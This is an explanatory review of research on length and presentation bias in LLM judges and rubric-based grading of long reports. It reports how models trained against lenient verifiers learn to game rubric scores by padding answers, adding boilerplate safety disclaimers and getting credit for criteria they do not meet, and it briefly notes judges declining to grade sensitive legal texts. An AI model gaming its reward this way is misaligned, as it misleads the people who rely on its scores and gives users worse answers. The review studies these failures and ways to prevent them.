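Wu and Aji (2025), in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. That ranking is wrong for most readers of a research report, who can forgive a grammatical mistake more easily than a false figure.

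Wu and Aji then had graders rate several qualities separately instead of giving one overall verdict. This clearly improved the language models' grading, especially on accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowdworkers'. One possible reason is that separate ratings can stop a grader from ignoring an error, but can't help a crowdworker who doesn't know the right answer to notice it.

GDPval offers a comparison on long professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader from GPT-5 and measured how often it agreed with the professionals. They coded each verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on a piece of work was then

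1 − |human verdict − automated verdict|

The automated grader's average agreement was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two professionals. Random guessing would score 50% on this measure, so the automated grader was 15.7 points above chance, about three-quarters of the professionals' 20.8.

This doesn't show whether the two kinds of grader responded to the same features. When professionals disagree this often, an automated grader that favours length or formatting more than they do could still agree with them almost as often as they agree with each other. The automated grader also agreed with people less on work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that language models often favour their own answers.

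### Human scores as the standard for a judge

Developers often treat agreement with people as the test of a good LLM judge, and some train the judge to increase it. This works only as well as the human scores do. Suppose people's scores follow

human score = quality + λ × length

where λ is the reward they give for length alone. A judge that predicts these scores perfectly must add λ × length as well. If it measures quality less well than people do, it may give length even more weight, as some e-rater models did.

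Removing the bias can then lower the judge's agreement with human graders, as happened when Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models to disfavour lists. A developer who looked only at agreement would undo the change, even if the judge's task was to check facts. For that task, the careful expert verdicts described earlier are a better standard than people's overall preferences.

A developer can also test the human graders before using their scores. One group could grade the 1,000-word report from the earlier example and another the padded 1,400-word version. If, over many such pairs, the first group credits an average of 12 criteria and the second 13, padding inflates the human scores by 5 points, and a judge trained to match them will probably learn to do the same.

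## Which criteria and grading instructions let length and presentation count?

Length and layout can affect a score most when criteria are broad, such as depth or clarity, because these don't specify what a report has to contain. Specific criteria limit this effect, but LLM judges with detailed rubrics have still chosen padded reports over the originals. Studies have found that a rubric can bring a judge's verdicts on research reports much closer to those of experts, but they didn't measure whether the judges still rewarded length.

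### Rewriting "thorough and well organised"

Suppose a rubric for the report on the solar subsidy includes the criterion "The report is thorough and well organised", worth up to 10 points. One grader might look for careful analysis, another for many topics, and another for headings and a high page count. All of them would be following the rubric. A more specific version could have five items worth 2 points each:

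| Aspect | Specific item | Text that looks right but should earn nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Estimates the subsidy's effect on installations and names the comparison behind the estimate | "Subsidies have played an important role in solar adoption." |
| Thorough | Gives the public cost of each additional installation | "The scheme represents a significant public investment." |
| Thorough | Names another possible cause of the rise and explains how it affects the estimate | "Many factors influence household decisions." |
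| Well organised | Says in the opening paragraph whether to extend the subsidy | An "Executive summary" heading above general background |
| Well organised | Gives the source and main weakness of the estimate next to it | Separate headings for findings, sources and limits |

A lenient judge could still credit the text in the last column, but another grader could easily spot the error by comparing the sentence with the item.

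Under the broad criterion, padding might raise the mark from 7 to 8, a gain of 1 point. Under the specific version, a report that already meets three items can gain only from the remaining two, worth 2 points each. If padding made the judge 5 percentage points more likely to credit each of these wrongly, the expected gain would be 2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.2 points. With a judge for whom that increase was 25 percentage points, the expected gain would again be 1 point, and the specific version would have no advantage.

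A yes-or-no format isn't enough by itself. "Is the report thorough?" is a yes-or-no question but still vague. "Uses headings and tables" is easy to check, but it rewards formatting even when it doesn't help. Specific items also cover only what the rubric's author thought of. If a report discovers that installers raised their prices by the full amount of the subsidy, it earns no credit for that under any of the five items. A rubric could keep one broad criterion, worth few points, for such findings.

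Holistic scores are also coarse. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), LLM judges that scored research reports one at a time used a narrow range of numbers, most often 80 and 85. Layout that only slightly influenced a judge could therefore raise a score by 5 points. When the same judges saw two reports together, their accuracy at picking the better one was 24.8 percentage points higher on average.

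### Five changes that left the argument alone

In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges with specific questions to answer still respond to presentation. The judges compared pairs of research reports on eight aspects of their reasoning, such as internal consistency, sufficient evidence and properly qualified conclusions. For each pair and aspect, a language model wrote a specific question, pointed to the passages to inspect and gave examples of good and bad practice.

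The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro alter 300 reports in five ways that kept the claims, evidence and reasoning the same. Two annotators checked the results and discarded versions with new content. Seven judges then compared the altered reports with the originals.

| Change | What the altered version did | Effect on the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Restated points in other words | The most consistent of the five |
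| Structure | Added light headings, numbering, signposts and short summaries | Noticeable |
| Labelled evidence | Listed existing statements as "evidence" | Noticeable |
| Explicit causes | Spelled out existing links as "because" and "therefore" | Between length and caveats |
| Caveats | Strengthened hedges and general statements about limits | The weakest overall |

The length test comes close to testing the on-topic padding that Wang and colleagues left out. It suggests that such padding can sway judges even when they have specific questions to answer, but these judges were comparing two reports rather than scoring one alone.

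The size of the effect is also hard to tell. Zhao and colleagues show the success rates in a chart without exact figures, and they count a success whenever the judge chooses the altered report, which doesn't by itself measure bias. If a judge chose the longer version in 40% of cases, chose the original in 40%, and called a tie in the rest, length would have a 40% success rate even though the judge had no preference for it. The difference between the two shares, as in Soumik's measure of style bias, would be more informative.

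The weak effect of caveats is encouraging, because one of the eight aspects rewards properly qualified conclusions and a general disclaimer might have earned easy credit. The specific questions may have kept the judges from rewarding disclaimers that added nothing. Or the judges' usual tendency to mark down hedging may have cancelled out any credit.

The way the researchers wrote the rubrics could have made the judges look more vulnerable than they are. The model that wrote the questions had both the original and the altered report, so it might have written a question about a difference between them, such as clearer signposts in one. Most report benchmarks use a rubric written before grading, which avoids this problem.

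In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues damaged one aspect of each report, for example by removing the link between a piece of evidence and a conclusion, and checked whether the judge marked the report down on that aspect alone. OpenAI's o3 did this best on most aspects, while Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 often marked the report down on undamaged aspects too. This is the halo effect again, even though the judges answered eight separate questions. An attractive layout can probably raise marks for unrelated qualities in the same way. The judges answered all eight questions in a single reply, so grading each criterion in a separate call, as *Autorubric* does, might help.

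### Does training a judge solve the problem?

Zhao and colleagues also trained their own judge, LogicJudge, starting from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the small model that often gave credit wrongly in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. They trained it on about 29,700 comparisons in which o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all chose the same winner, whichever report came first.

LogicJudge agreed with human experts on 73–75% of pairs across three sets of questions, slightly more than any other judge. On the 102 pairs from deep research benchmarks, it agreed with them on 74.5% and Qwen3-Max on 73.5%, a difference of one pair.

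The judge was fairly resistant to the alterations overall, but length was still one of its two main weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when two reports make the same argument, little else distinguishes them, and restating a point can make its support look easier to follow. The training data may also explain the weakness. If the three models that supplied the verdicts all prefer longer reports, requiring them to agree would keep that preference in the data, and checking both orders wouldn't remove it.

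### When the judge doesn't have the rubric

Liu and colleagues studied why LLM judges choose the wrong report. They collected reports by different research agents on the same question, scored them with the rubrics of two existing benchmarks, and had people check the rankings. The LLM judges then tried to pick the better report without seeing the rubric.

The researchers analysed 52 errors by three judges (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 20 hard cases. They also had a language model classify all of the judges' errors.

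| Cause of the error | 52 errors, classified by hand | All errors, classified automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by features outside the rubric | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Lacked the necessary knowledge | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| Overlooked missing or invented sources | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| Favoured structure or length | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| Other, all with no reasoning from the judge | 13.5% | 12.1% |

Structure and length account for only four of the 52 errors. In the automated analysis, DeepSeek-V3 made about 80% of the errors of this kind, so a different set of judges could have given a very different figure.

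Another reason the 7.7% figure is low is that Liu and colleagues compared only reports whose lengths were within 10% of each other, not counting web addresses. Even a judge's strong preference for long reports would have little effect when the lengths are so similar. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often length misleads judges in ordinary benchmarks, where one report can be four times as long as another.

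One pair of reports in the paper's own examples shouldn't have passed the length filter, unless web addresses explain most of the difference in size. Both reports were about Streamable HTTP, a technique for connecting AI models to outside tools. DeepSeek-V3 preferred the 27.0-kilobyte report to the 6.2-kilobyte one because it had diagrams, code samples and clearer headings. The shorter report had the higher rubric score and cited the official specification, while the longer one took its performance figures from a single blog.

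Presentation may also have contributed to errors that Liu and colleagues put in other categories. In one case they count as a sourcing error, Gemini, acting as the judge, chose a report with no reference list because it contained precise figures, such as a "60.82% power reduction", while acknowledging that the sources might not be real.

The largest category should be interpreted differently, because a judge that hasn't seen the rubric can only guess what it rewards. One case compared two reports on whether small language models improve more through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) or distillation (learning from a larger model's output). Reasons why distillation works better were worth 6 of the rubric's 18 points. One report covered all of them and scored 10, while the other covered none and scored 6. All three judges preferred the lower-scoring report, which had newer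 sources and more concrete results. Many readers would value those qualities too, so the 63.5% includes reasonable differences of opinion as well as bias. Still, the figure shows that a judge without the rubric often measures something other than what the rubric's author intended.

### Broad coverage that misses the question

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares LLM judges with experts on several kinds of long text. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, includes 200 Chinese research reports of about 2,000 to 158,000 tokens, with a median of about 9,600.

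One example shows how broad coverage can mislead a judge. A user asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecules is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered the software's commands and other general topics at length, but had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A criterion such as "Explains how to choose the field's direction when the orientation is unknown" would have drawn attention to the gap.

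In another example, Qwen3-Max gave 8.85 to a report of about 14,000 tokens that people scored at 5.37. The question was again about Streamable HTTP, but the report mostly described a different streaming method. Chen and colleagues attribute this error to confusion between the two concepts. Liu and colleagues blame structure for an error on the same topic, although they studied different reports. A judge that doesn't know the subject well probably relies more on appearance, so the two explanations can overlap.

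The judges also failed in ways that had little to do with a report's quality. When the researchers swapped the order of two medical reviews, judges contradicted their earlier choice in 21–56% of cases, depending on the model. Some judges declined to grade texts on sensitive legal subjects. In other cases, the reports and grading material together were too long for the model to read. This limits how detailed a rubric can be, especially when the judge also gets a reference report for comparison.

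### How much does a rubric help?

Chen and colleagues ran eight judges (seven models, one of them in two modes) with and without a rubric. The table gives the average share of pairs that the judges ranked in the same order as the human graders.

| Type of text | No rubric | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese research reports | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Research reports with their original layout, Chinese and English | 0.42 | 0.48 |
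| Scientific surveys, structure | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Scientific surveys, content | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Creative writing | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Medical reviews, insight | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Part of the large gain on the Chinese research reports may come from fewer ties, because a tie counts as an error unless the experts' scores were also tied. But the judges' rank correlation with the experts also rose, from an average of 0.37 to 0.49, so better ranking must account for some of the gain. Giving the judge a reference report helped less than the rubric did, raising accuracy to only 0.63.

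The lower scores on survey content and medical reviews show that a rubric can also mislead a judge. The surveys might be useful for studying length bias, since the shortest type averaged about 2,200 tokens and the longest about 47,000, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether the judges' errors favoured the longer surveys.

Human graders also benefit from clearer criteria. When Zhao and colleagues' three experts compared reports without a rubric, their agreement beyond chance was 0.37, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.67 with general definitions of the eight aspects and to 0.71 with specific questions for each pair of reports, so most of the improvement came from defining the aspects. LLM judges' agreement with the experts rose in the same order, but the researchers tested the altered reports only with the specific questions, so their results can't show whether those questions reduced the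 preference for length.

In an earlier study, *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of paragraph-length answers. They report that finer-grained evaluation helps reduce the effects of style and length on some metrics, but they give figures only for agreement with people and don't measure how much the effect of length shrank.

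With more detailed grading instructions, the correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.55 on ambiguous factual questions and from 0.83 to 0.85 on open-ended ones. It fell slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49, on questions about Wikipedia pages. The more detailed instructions also seemed to introduce a different style bias, a preference for answers with rarer words.

Xian and colleagues aren't consistent about length either. They say in their introduction that LLM judges have no significant length bias, but in their conclusion that these judges tend to favour longer answers. The detailed results support the conclusion, because LLM judges seldom gave long answers low scores, while people showed no such reluctance. However, longer answers may have been better on average.

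### Instructions, quotations, penalties and stronger judges

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length and layout, but none of these four studies tested it. Kharchenko and colleagues' instruction not to penalise hedging is the closest evidence, and it helped only a little. Zhao and colleagues clearly instructed their judges to assess reasoning, but padding still influenced them. An instruction to ignore length and layout is easy to add, but it may not work.

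Requiring a quotation for every point should help more, because the judge has to find the passage that earns the credit. Wang and colleagues required this of their judges but never tested them without the requirement, so its effect is unknown. A judge can still quote a passage that only sounds relevant, and the altered reports that merely labelled existing statements as "evidence" influenced several judges. A better instruction would have the judge quote a passage and then check it against every part of the criterion. For the cost item in the rewritten rubric, the quotation would have to give an amount of money and identify it as the cost per additional installation.

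A penalty for padding works only if the judge notices the padding. In the first section's example, 400 words of padding raised the expected score by 2 points. A 5-point deduction would cancel that gain if the judge flagged padded reports 40 percentage points more often than unpadded ones (0.4 × 5 = 2). Wang and colleagues' judges seldom applied their penalty for inadequate substitutes, though it isn't clear how many cases deserved it.

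People also find it hard to judge faults spread across a whole report. Even with specific questions, Zhao and colleagues' experts had an agreement of only 0.42 on internal consistency, compared with 0.68–0.78 on the other seven aspects. Checking for contradictions or repetition means comparing distant passages, so "Contains unnecessary text" would be a poor criterion. "Explains the same finding in full more than twice" is easier to apply, especially if the judge has to quote each repetition, but it would miss padding that doesn't repeat anything.

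GPT-5's much lower rate of wrongful credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' study suggests that a stronger judge can help, but a newer or more capable model isn't always a better judge of long reports. On the Chinese research reports, GPT-5.2 reached an accuracy of 0.47 without a rubric, compared with 0.56 for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Adding a rubric made more difference on these reports than changing the judge, and brought the accuracy of all eight judges to between 0.69 and 0.72.

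More reasoning isn't a reliable remedy either. Turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode lowered its average accuracy across Chen and colleagues' tests from 0.58 to 0.53. In ReportLogic, o3 was often too forgiving when a report left out a step in its argument, perhaps because it filled in the missing step itself. A judge that does this could also give credit for a point that padding only hints at.

Liu and colleagues recommend combining judges from different developers. This could reduce the effect of one judge's weakness, such as DeepSeek-V3's preference for structure, but it can't remove a preference that all the judges share. Zhao and colleagues tried a majority vote of o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with experts on 67–74% of pairs, about as often as the best single judges. They didn't test the vote on the altered reports.

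## What happens when a model is trained to raise its rubric score?

In the best-measured case, training on rubric scores made a model's medical answers almost three times as long, though still under 1,000 words. The longer answers covered more of the rubric's criteria, but LLM judges that didn't see the rubric usually preferred the original model's shorter ones. Researchers have also trained models on rubric scores to write long reports. Benchmark scores rose, but the main results don't show how much longer the reports became.

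### Why a small bias matters more in training

If an LLM judge gives 2 extra points for padding, a model trained to raise its rubric score can learn to pad every answer. When a developer uses the scores only to compare systems, the same bias distorts the comparison by 2 points. Researchers call an LLM judge a verifier when its grades serve as the training reward.

The three training studies in this section all use versions of one method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt and the verifier scores them. In the standard form of the method, each answer then gets

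advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers that all deserve 60 points, and padding raises two of them to 62. The average is 61 and the standard deviation is 1, so the padded answers have an advantage of +1 and the concise ones −1. If the two longer answers had earned 80 points by meeting four more criteria, the advantages would be the same. So when the answers don't differ in other ways, a 2-point grading error affects training as much as a 20-point improvement. Answers usually do differ in other ways, but those differences vary from prompt to prompt, while a reward for padding always favors longer answers.

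### Training with a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics, but training did not use its grades. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each subject.

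With the weak verifier, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On medical prompts, the panel's score rose from 24.6 to a peak of 37.9 out of 100, then slipped to 36.0. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the verifier newly credited. The share that all three panel judges rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, that share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

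Training with the weak verifier still helped at first. That model's score on HealthBench, whose rubrics were not used in training, rose from 21.4 to 29.3, then fell to 27.7. The model trained with the strong verifier finished at 31.6.

Answers grew longer in all four runs. With the weak verifier, they became 4.1 times as long in medicine and 2.4 times as long in science, compared with 2.8 and 1.6 times with the strong verifier. Loose matching would produce this difference, but there was only one run of each kind. A limit of 2,000 tokens per answer may have restricted growth in the medical run with the weak verifier. If its answers began at about 2,100 characters, as in the medical run with the strong verifier, they ended at around 8,600, which is close to 2,000 tokens.

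### Higher scores, worse answers

A strong verifier didn't solve the problem. For the medical run with a strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, both with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The paper's table of counts gives 86.3% and 82.2%, excluding ties, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both sets show the reversal.

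Without the rubric, the judges also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Most of the extra rubric points probably reflected real improvement rather than score inflation, because the trained model's answers had more of the required content. But adding that content made the answers worse in ways that the rubric barely covered.

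However, the judges without the rubric weren't neutral about length. They were told to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. Their scale for factual correctness also counted errors rather than measuring the error rate, so an answer with one or two minor errors got 5 and one with five or more false claims got 1. If 10% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and one with 60 has six, so the longer answer scores much lower although it is just as reliable per claim. Counting errors is reasonable, since a patient reading the longer answer sees four more false claims, but part of the fall in correctness may reflect length.

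Overall preference also depends on how much a reader values brevity. A doctor checking for overlooked causes might prefer the more complete answer, while a worried patient might prefer the shorter one. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel's verdicts on individual criteria against those of experts, but did not have people compare the original and trained models' answers.

### Which criteria did the model learn to meet?

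Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics focused far more on what to include than on what to avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria for what to include (presence criteria) carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for what to avoid (absence criteria) carried 8.6%. The rest was unclassified. The table shows how often the original and trained models met each kind.

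| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
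| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

With these weights, a gain of 1 percentage point on presence criteria offsets a loss of more than 10 points on absence criteria (90.2/8.6 = 10.5). A model that adds ten relevant facts and two false ones would usually score higher.

The model improved most on safety disclaimers. "Consult a doctor before taking any action" fits almost any medical answer, so the model could earn these points without learning any medicine. Among the criteria about facts, it improved most on mentioning topics and least on stating specific facts, which are harder to get right.

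Scores on the style and format criteria rose by only 5.7 points. These criteria cover plain language as well as layout, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't count headings, lists or bold text, so the study doesn't show whether formatting increased along with length.

Over the strong medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The numbers of factual claims and false claims also rose, though the paper shows the amounts only in charts. To relate these changes to the rubric, the researchers followed the same prompts through training and subtracted each prompt's average, so that hard prompts wouldn't distort the result. Success on presence criteria correlated with length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20), but had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). Success on absence criteria was unrelated to length.

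These correlations fit the explanation but don't prove it, because any two things that rise steadily during training will correlate, even if neither causes the other. A better test would train the same model with more weight on absence criteria and check whether its answers grew less. Mahmoud and colleagues name this kind of experiment as a next step.

Mahmoud and colleagues found the same pattern, but weaker, when they gave the trained model HealthBench's prompts. Its answers were 1.7 times as long as the original model's, and the judges without the rubric scored them only 0.24 points lower overall. The researchers say the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria. The smaller growth in length is a likelier reason for the judges' scores, which the rubrics can't have affected because the model hadn't trained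 on them and the judges didn't see them.

The study's other limits make it hard to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere. The researchers trained each setup only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. When they repeated the weak-verifier medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongful new credit again rose by about 25 percentage points. However, they report the comparison without the rubric only for the smallest model. The original model met only 27.6% of the presence criteria by weight. A capable research agent starts with fewer criteria left to meet, so its reports might grow less.

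### Training on long reports

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write cited reports. They trained it first on examples of GPT-5 doing research, then to raise its rubric score. A language model wrote the initial criteria for each question from web search results, and added more during training after comparing the latest answers. Positive criteria rewarded useful information that the rubric had missed, and negative criteria penalised tricks such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.

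Rubric training raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. The main results don't include report lengths, so they don't show how much of this gain came with extra text. These benchmarks reward coverage heavily, so the score could rise even if the reports became more padded.

Shao and colleagues found that the version of the model with the highest training reward didn't always score best on the benchmarks. They suspect that the training tasks and rubrics differed too much from those in the benchmarks, and that the model may have learned to produce whatever the training judge scored highly. That could include length, but they don't single it out.

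Broad criteria worked poorly as a reward. In a shorter experiment, Shao and colleagues used one general grading prompt for every question. The score on a benchmark of scientific literature reviews rose from 73.4 to 80.6, but the scores on the other three fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points. Rubrics written for each question from search results gave a better average, 56.7 compared with 54.8, but they also lowered the score on one benchmark by 1.7 points.

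*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to write the rubrics. Experts compared pairs of reports on 5,651 questions, and the model earned a reward when its rubric scored the experts' preferred report higher. On new pairs, the rubrics scored the preferred report higher 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs.

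The researchers then used these rubrics to train Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open research agent. Its overall score on the DeepResearch Bench benchmark rose from 41.8 to 49.3. Training on rubrics written by GPT-5 brought it to 43.4. With the researchers' rubrics, comprehensiveness and depth each rose by more than 9 points and readability by 6.3, though the LLM judge may have been responding partly to layout when it scored readability. Lv and colleagues don't give the reports' lengths before or after training, so their study doesn't establish whether the agent learned to write longer reports.

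The design has one safeguard against length bias, the guidelines given to the experts. Under these guidelines, longer reports aren't automatically better, padding should count against a report, and headings and bold text shouldn't be decisive. This may have kept some of the usual preference for length out of the rubrics, but nobody tested whether the experts followed the guidelines.

The prompt for writing the report includes an instruction not to add "uncertainty disclaimers", so the trained agent might write with too much confidence regardless of what the rubric rewards. The study therefore can't show whether training on rubric scores alone would make a model hedge less.

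### Would negative criteria be enough?

Penalties make up about 12.5% of the total weight in Lv and colleagues' rubrics, but many of them don't discourage extra text. Their published example, a rubric for a report on common network failures, has ten positive criteria worth 34 points, including 5 for a clear structure. It deducts 2 points for technical errors, 2 for listing failures without analysing them and 1 for irrelevant content. A writer would avoid the second penalty by writing more. Only the penalty for irrelevant content applies to unnecessary text, and it wouldn't cover on-topic padding. The rubric-writing instructions suggest a conciseness criterion only if the question requires it, and classify it as optional, worth 1 or 2 points.

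Increasing the weight of existing absence criteria may not help much either. In the strong medical run, success on presence criteria rose by 14.9 percentage points and success on absence criteria fell by 2.0. If absence criteria carried a share *a* of the weight, the trained model's gain would be

(1 − a) × 14.9 − a × 2.0

and it would stay positive until *a* reached 0.88. Training with different weights would have produced a different model, but the calculation shows how little these criteria registered the loss of conciseness and relevance. A rubric would need new criteria aimed at those qualities, such as a penalty for explaining the same finding in full more than twice.

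If a rubric puts too much weight on faults, the model could learn to say as little as possible, because a very short answer avoids most of them.

### Updating the rubric during training

A developer can't anticipate every trick a model will learn, so a fixed rubric will miss some. Updating the rubric during training, as Shao and colleagues did, lets the developer add a penalty once a bad habit appears. Without the updates, their model's average score was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. They don't report how much of this benefit came from the negative criteria and how much from the positive ones, and the positive criteria could encourage longer reports.

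The way they chose criteria could also let padding through. They dropped any criterion on which all the answers to a question got the same score, then kept those with the most varied scores. This saves money, because a criterion that can't separate the answers gives the model nothing to learn from. But if every answer contains padding, they all get the same score on "Contains padding", so the procedure drops that criterion when the developer most needs it. A comparative criterion, such as "Has more padding than the other answers", would still separate them.

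Updating the rubric also makes scores harder to compare over time, since a rise could mean a better model or an easier rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, suggest, but haven't tested, regrading a fixed set of answers throughout training and checking whether each criterion still ranks them in the same order. Including padded versions of good answers in that set would also show whether the verifier was giving padding more credit as training went on.

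### Putting a length penalty in the reward

A developer can also make the model pay for each extra word. Shan and Shao mention length penalties as one of the signals used in training. A simple version is

reward = rubric score − p × (words above the target / 100)

Suppose the target is 1,000 words, and 400 words of padding earn an expected 2 points through wrongful credit, as in the first section's example. A penalty of p = 0.5 points per 100 words over the target cancels that gain. If 400 useful words meet another criterion, worth 5 points, p must stay below 1.25 or the model will learn to leave them out. Any value between 0.5 and 1.25 discourages the padding but still rewards the useful words.

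That range can disappear if the verifier is too lenient. If it were three times as lenient, the padding would earn 6 points and p would have to exceed 1.5 to deter it, but a penalty that high would also outweigh the points for the useful passage. Some criteria also take more words to meet than others. At p = 1, a 700-word explanation that meets one 5-point criterion would lose 7 points, so the model would learn to omit it. The developer would also have to set separate targets for different kinds of question, such as a brief factual question and a comparison of ten countries.

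A length penalty still works when every answer is padded, because the longest answer loses the most. But it penalizes substance as well as padding, so it needs to be paired with a verifier that distinguishes the two. Neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor Lv and colleagues included a length penalty. Shao and colleagues describe three extra rewards, which concern format, searching and citations rather than length.

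### Better verifiers and earlier stopping

The best-supported remedy is a stronger verifier. In Mahmoud and colleagues' four runs, overall quality, scored without the rubric, fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science when the verifier was stronger. Even in science, the trained model's answers won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model's.

A developer who can't afford a better verifier could stop training before the model starts to exploit the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate

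gap = average log-probability of the answer without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model becomes more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric. The gap closely followed the panel's scores in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91–0.97. With the weak verifiers, it stopped improving partway through training, at about the same time as the panel's scores did.

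This signal can reveal a verifier's mistakes but not a poor rubric, because the panel scores it follows come from the same rubric. In the strong medical run, it kept improving until the end, even though the judges who weren't given the rubric preferred the original model. To catch that problem, a developer could have people compare answers from before and after training without seeing the rubric, and stop training when people no longer prefer the newer answers.

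## Can scores be corrected for length after grading?

Scores can be partly corrected with a formula that removes the average advantage of longer answers, and OpenAI already has one for medical answers. But the formula subtracts as much for useful content as for padding of the same length, so it also takes away points that a longer answer deserved. The coefficient in OpenAI's formula comes from short answers and gives absurd results for a report of 5,000 words.

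### A fixed price for each character

A length adjustment is a correction that someone calculates from the length of the text after the grader has finished. HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests models on 525 conversations with clinicians and adjusts each rubric score like this:

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

Here, s is the rubric score as a fraction, length is the number of characters in the final answer, and c is 0.0000294. On a 100-point scale, the correction subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers.

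In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) trace the rule to the assumption that shorter answers are denser and more useful, and they tuned their own medical system to it.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. The table shows average scores for two models that answered without extended reasoning, with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 67.94 | 62.36 |
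| After adjustment | 57.76 | 59.08 |
| Points lost | 10.18 | 3.28 |
| Implied average length | about 5,500 characters | about 3,100 characters |

The last row comes from the formula. Claude Opus 5 lost 0.1018 as a fraction, so its answers averaged 0.1018 / 0.0000294 + 2,000 = 5,463 characters. The same calculation gives 3,116 characters for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Claude led by 5.58 points before the adjustment and trailed by 1.32 after it. The adjustment lowered Claude's score by 6.9 points relative to its rival's because of a length gap of about 2,350 characters. If c had been a fifth smaller, Claude would have stayed ahead, so the order of these two models depends on how precisely OpenAI estimated c. The order also depends on the judge, because OpenAI's grader for the benchmark is GPT-5.4 and a different judge may reward length more or less.

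### Where does the coefficient come from?

Comparing models that write long answers with models that write short ones would mix the effect of length with the effect of ability, so OpenAI compared scores and lengths across verbosity settings.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed this approach and published the steps in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. (They are not the ReportLogic team.) Their benchmark has two kinds of open-ended task. Standardised scenarios state a clinical question and give the facts needed to answer it, while real-world scenarios present a full laboratory report and leave the model to work out what matters. The score is the share of rubric points earned, but an answer with a safety-critical error scores zero.

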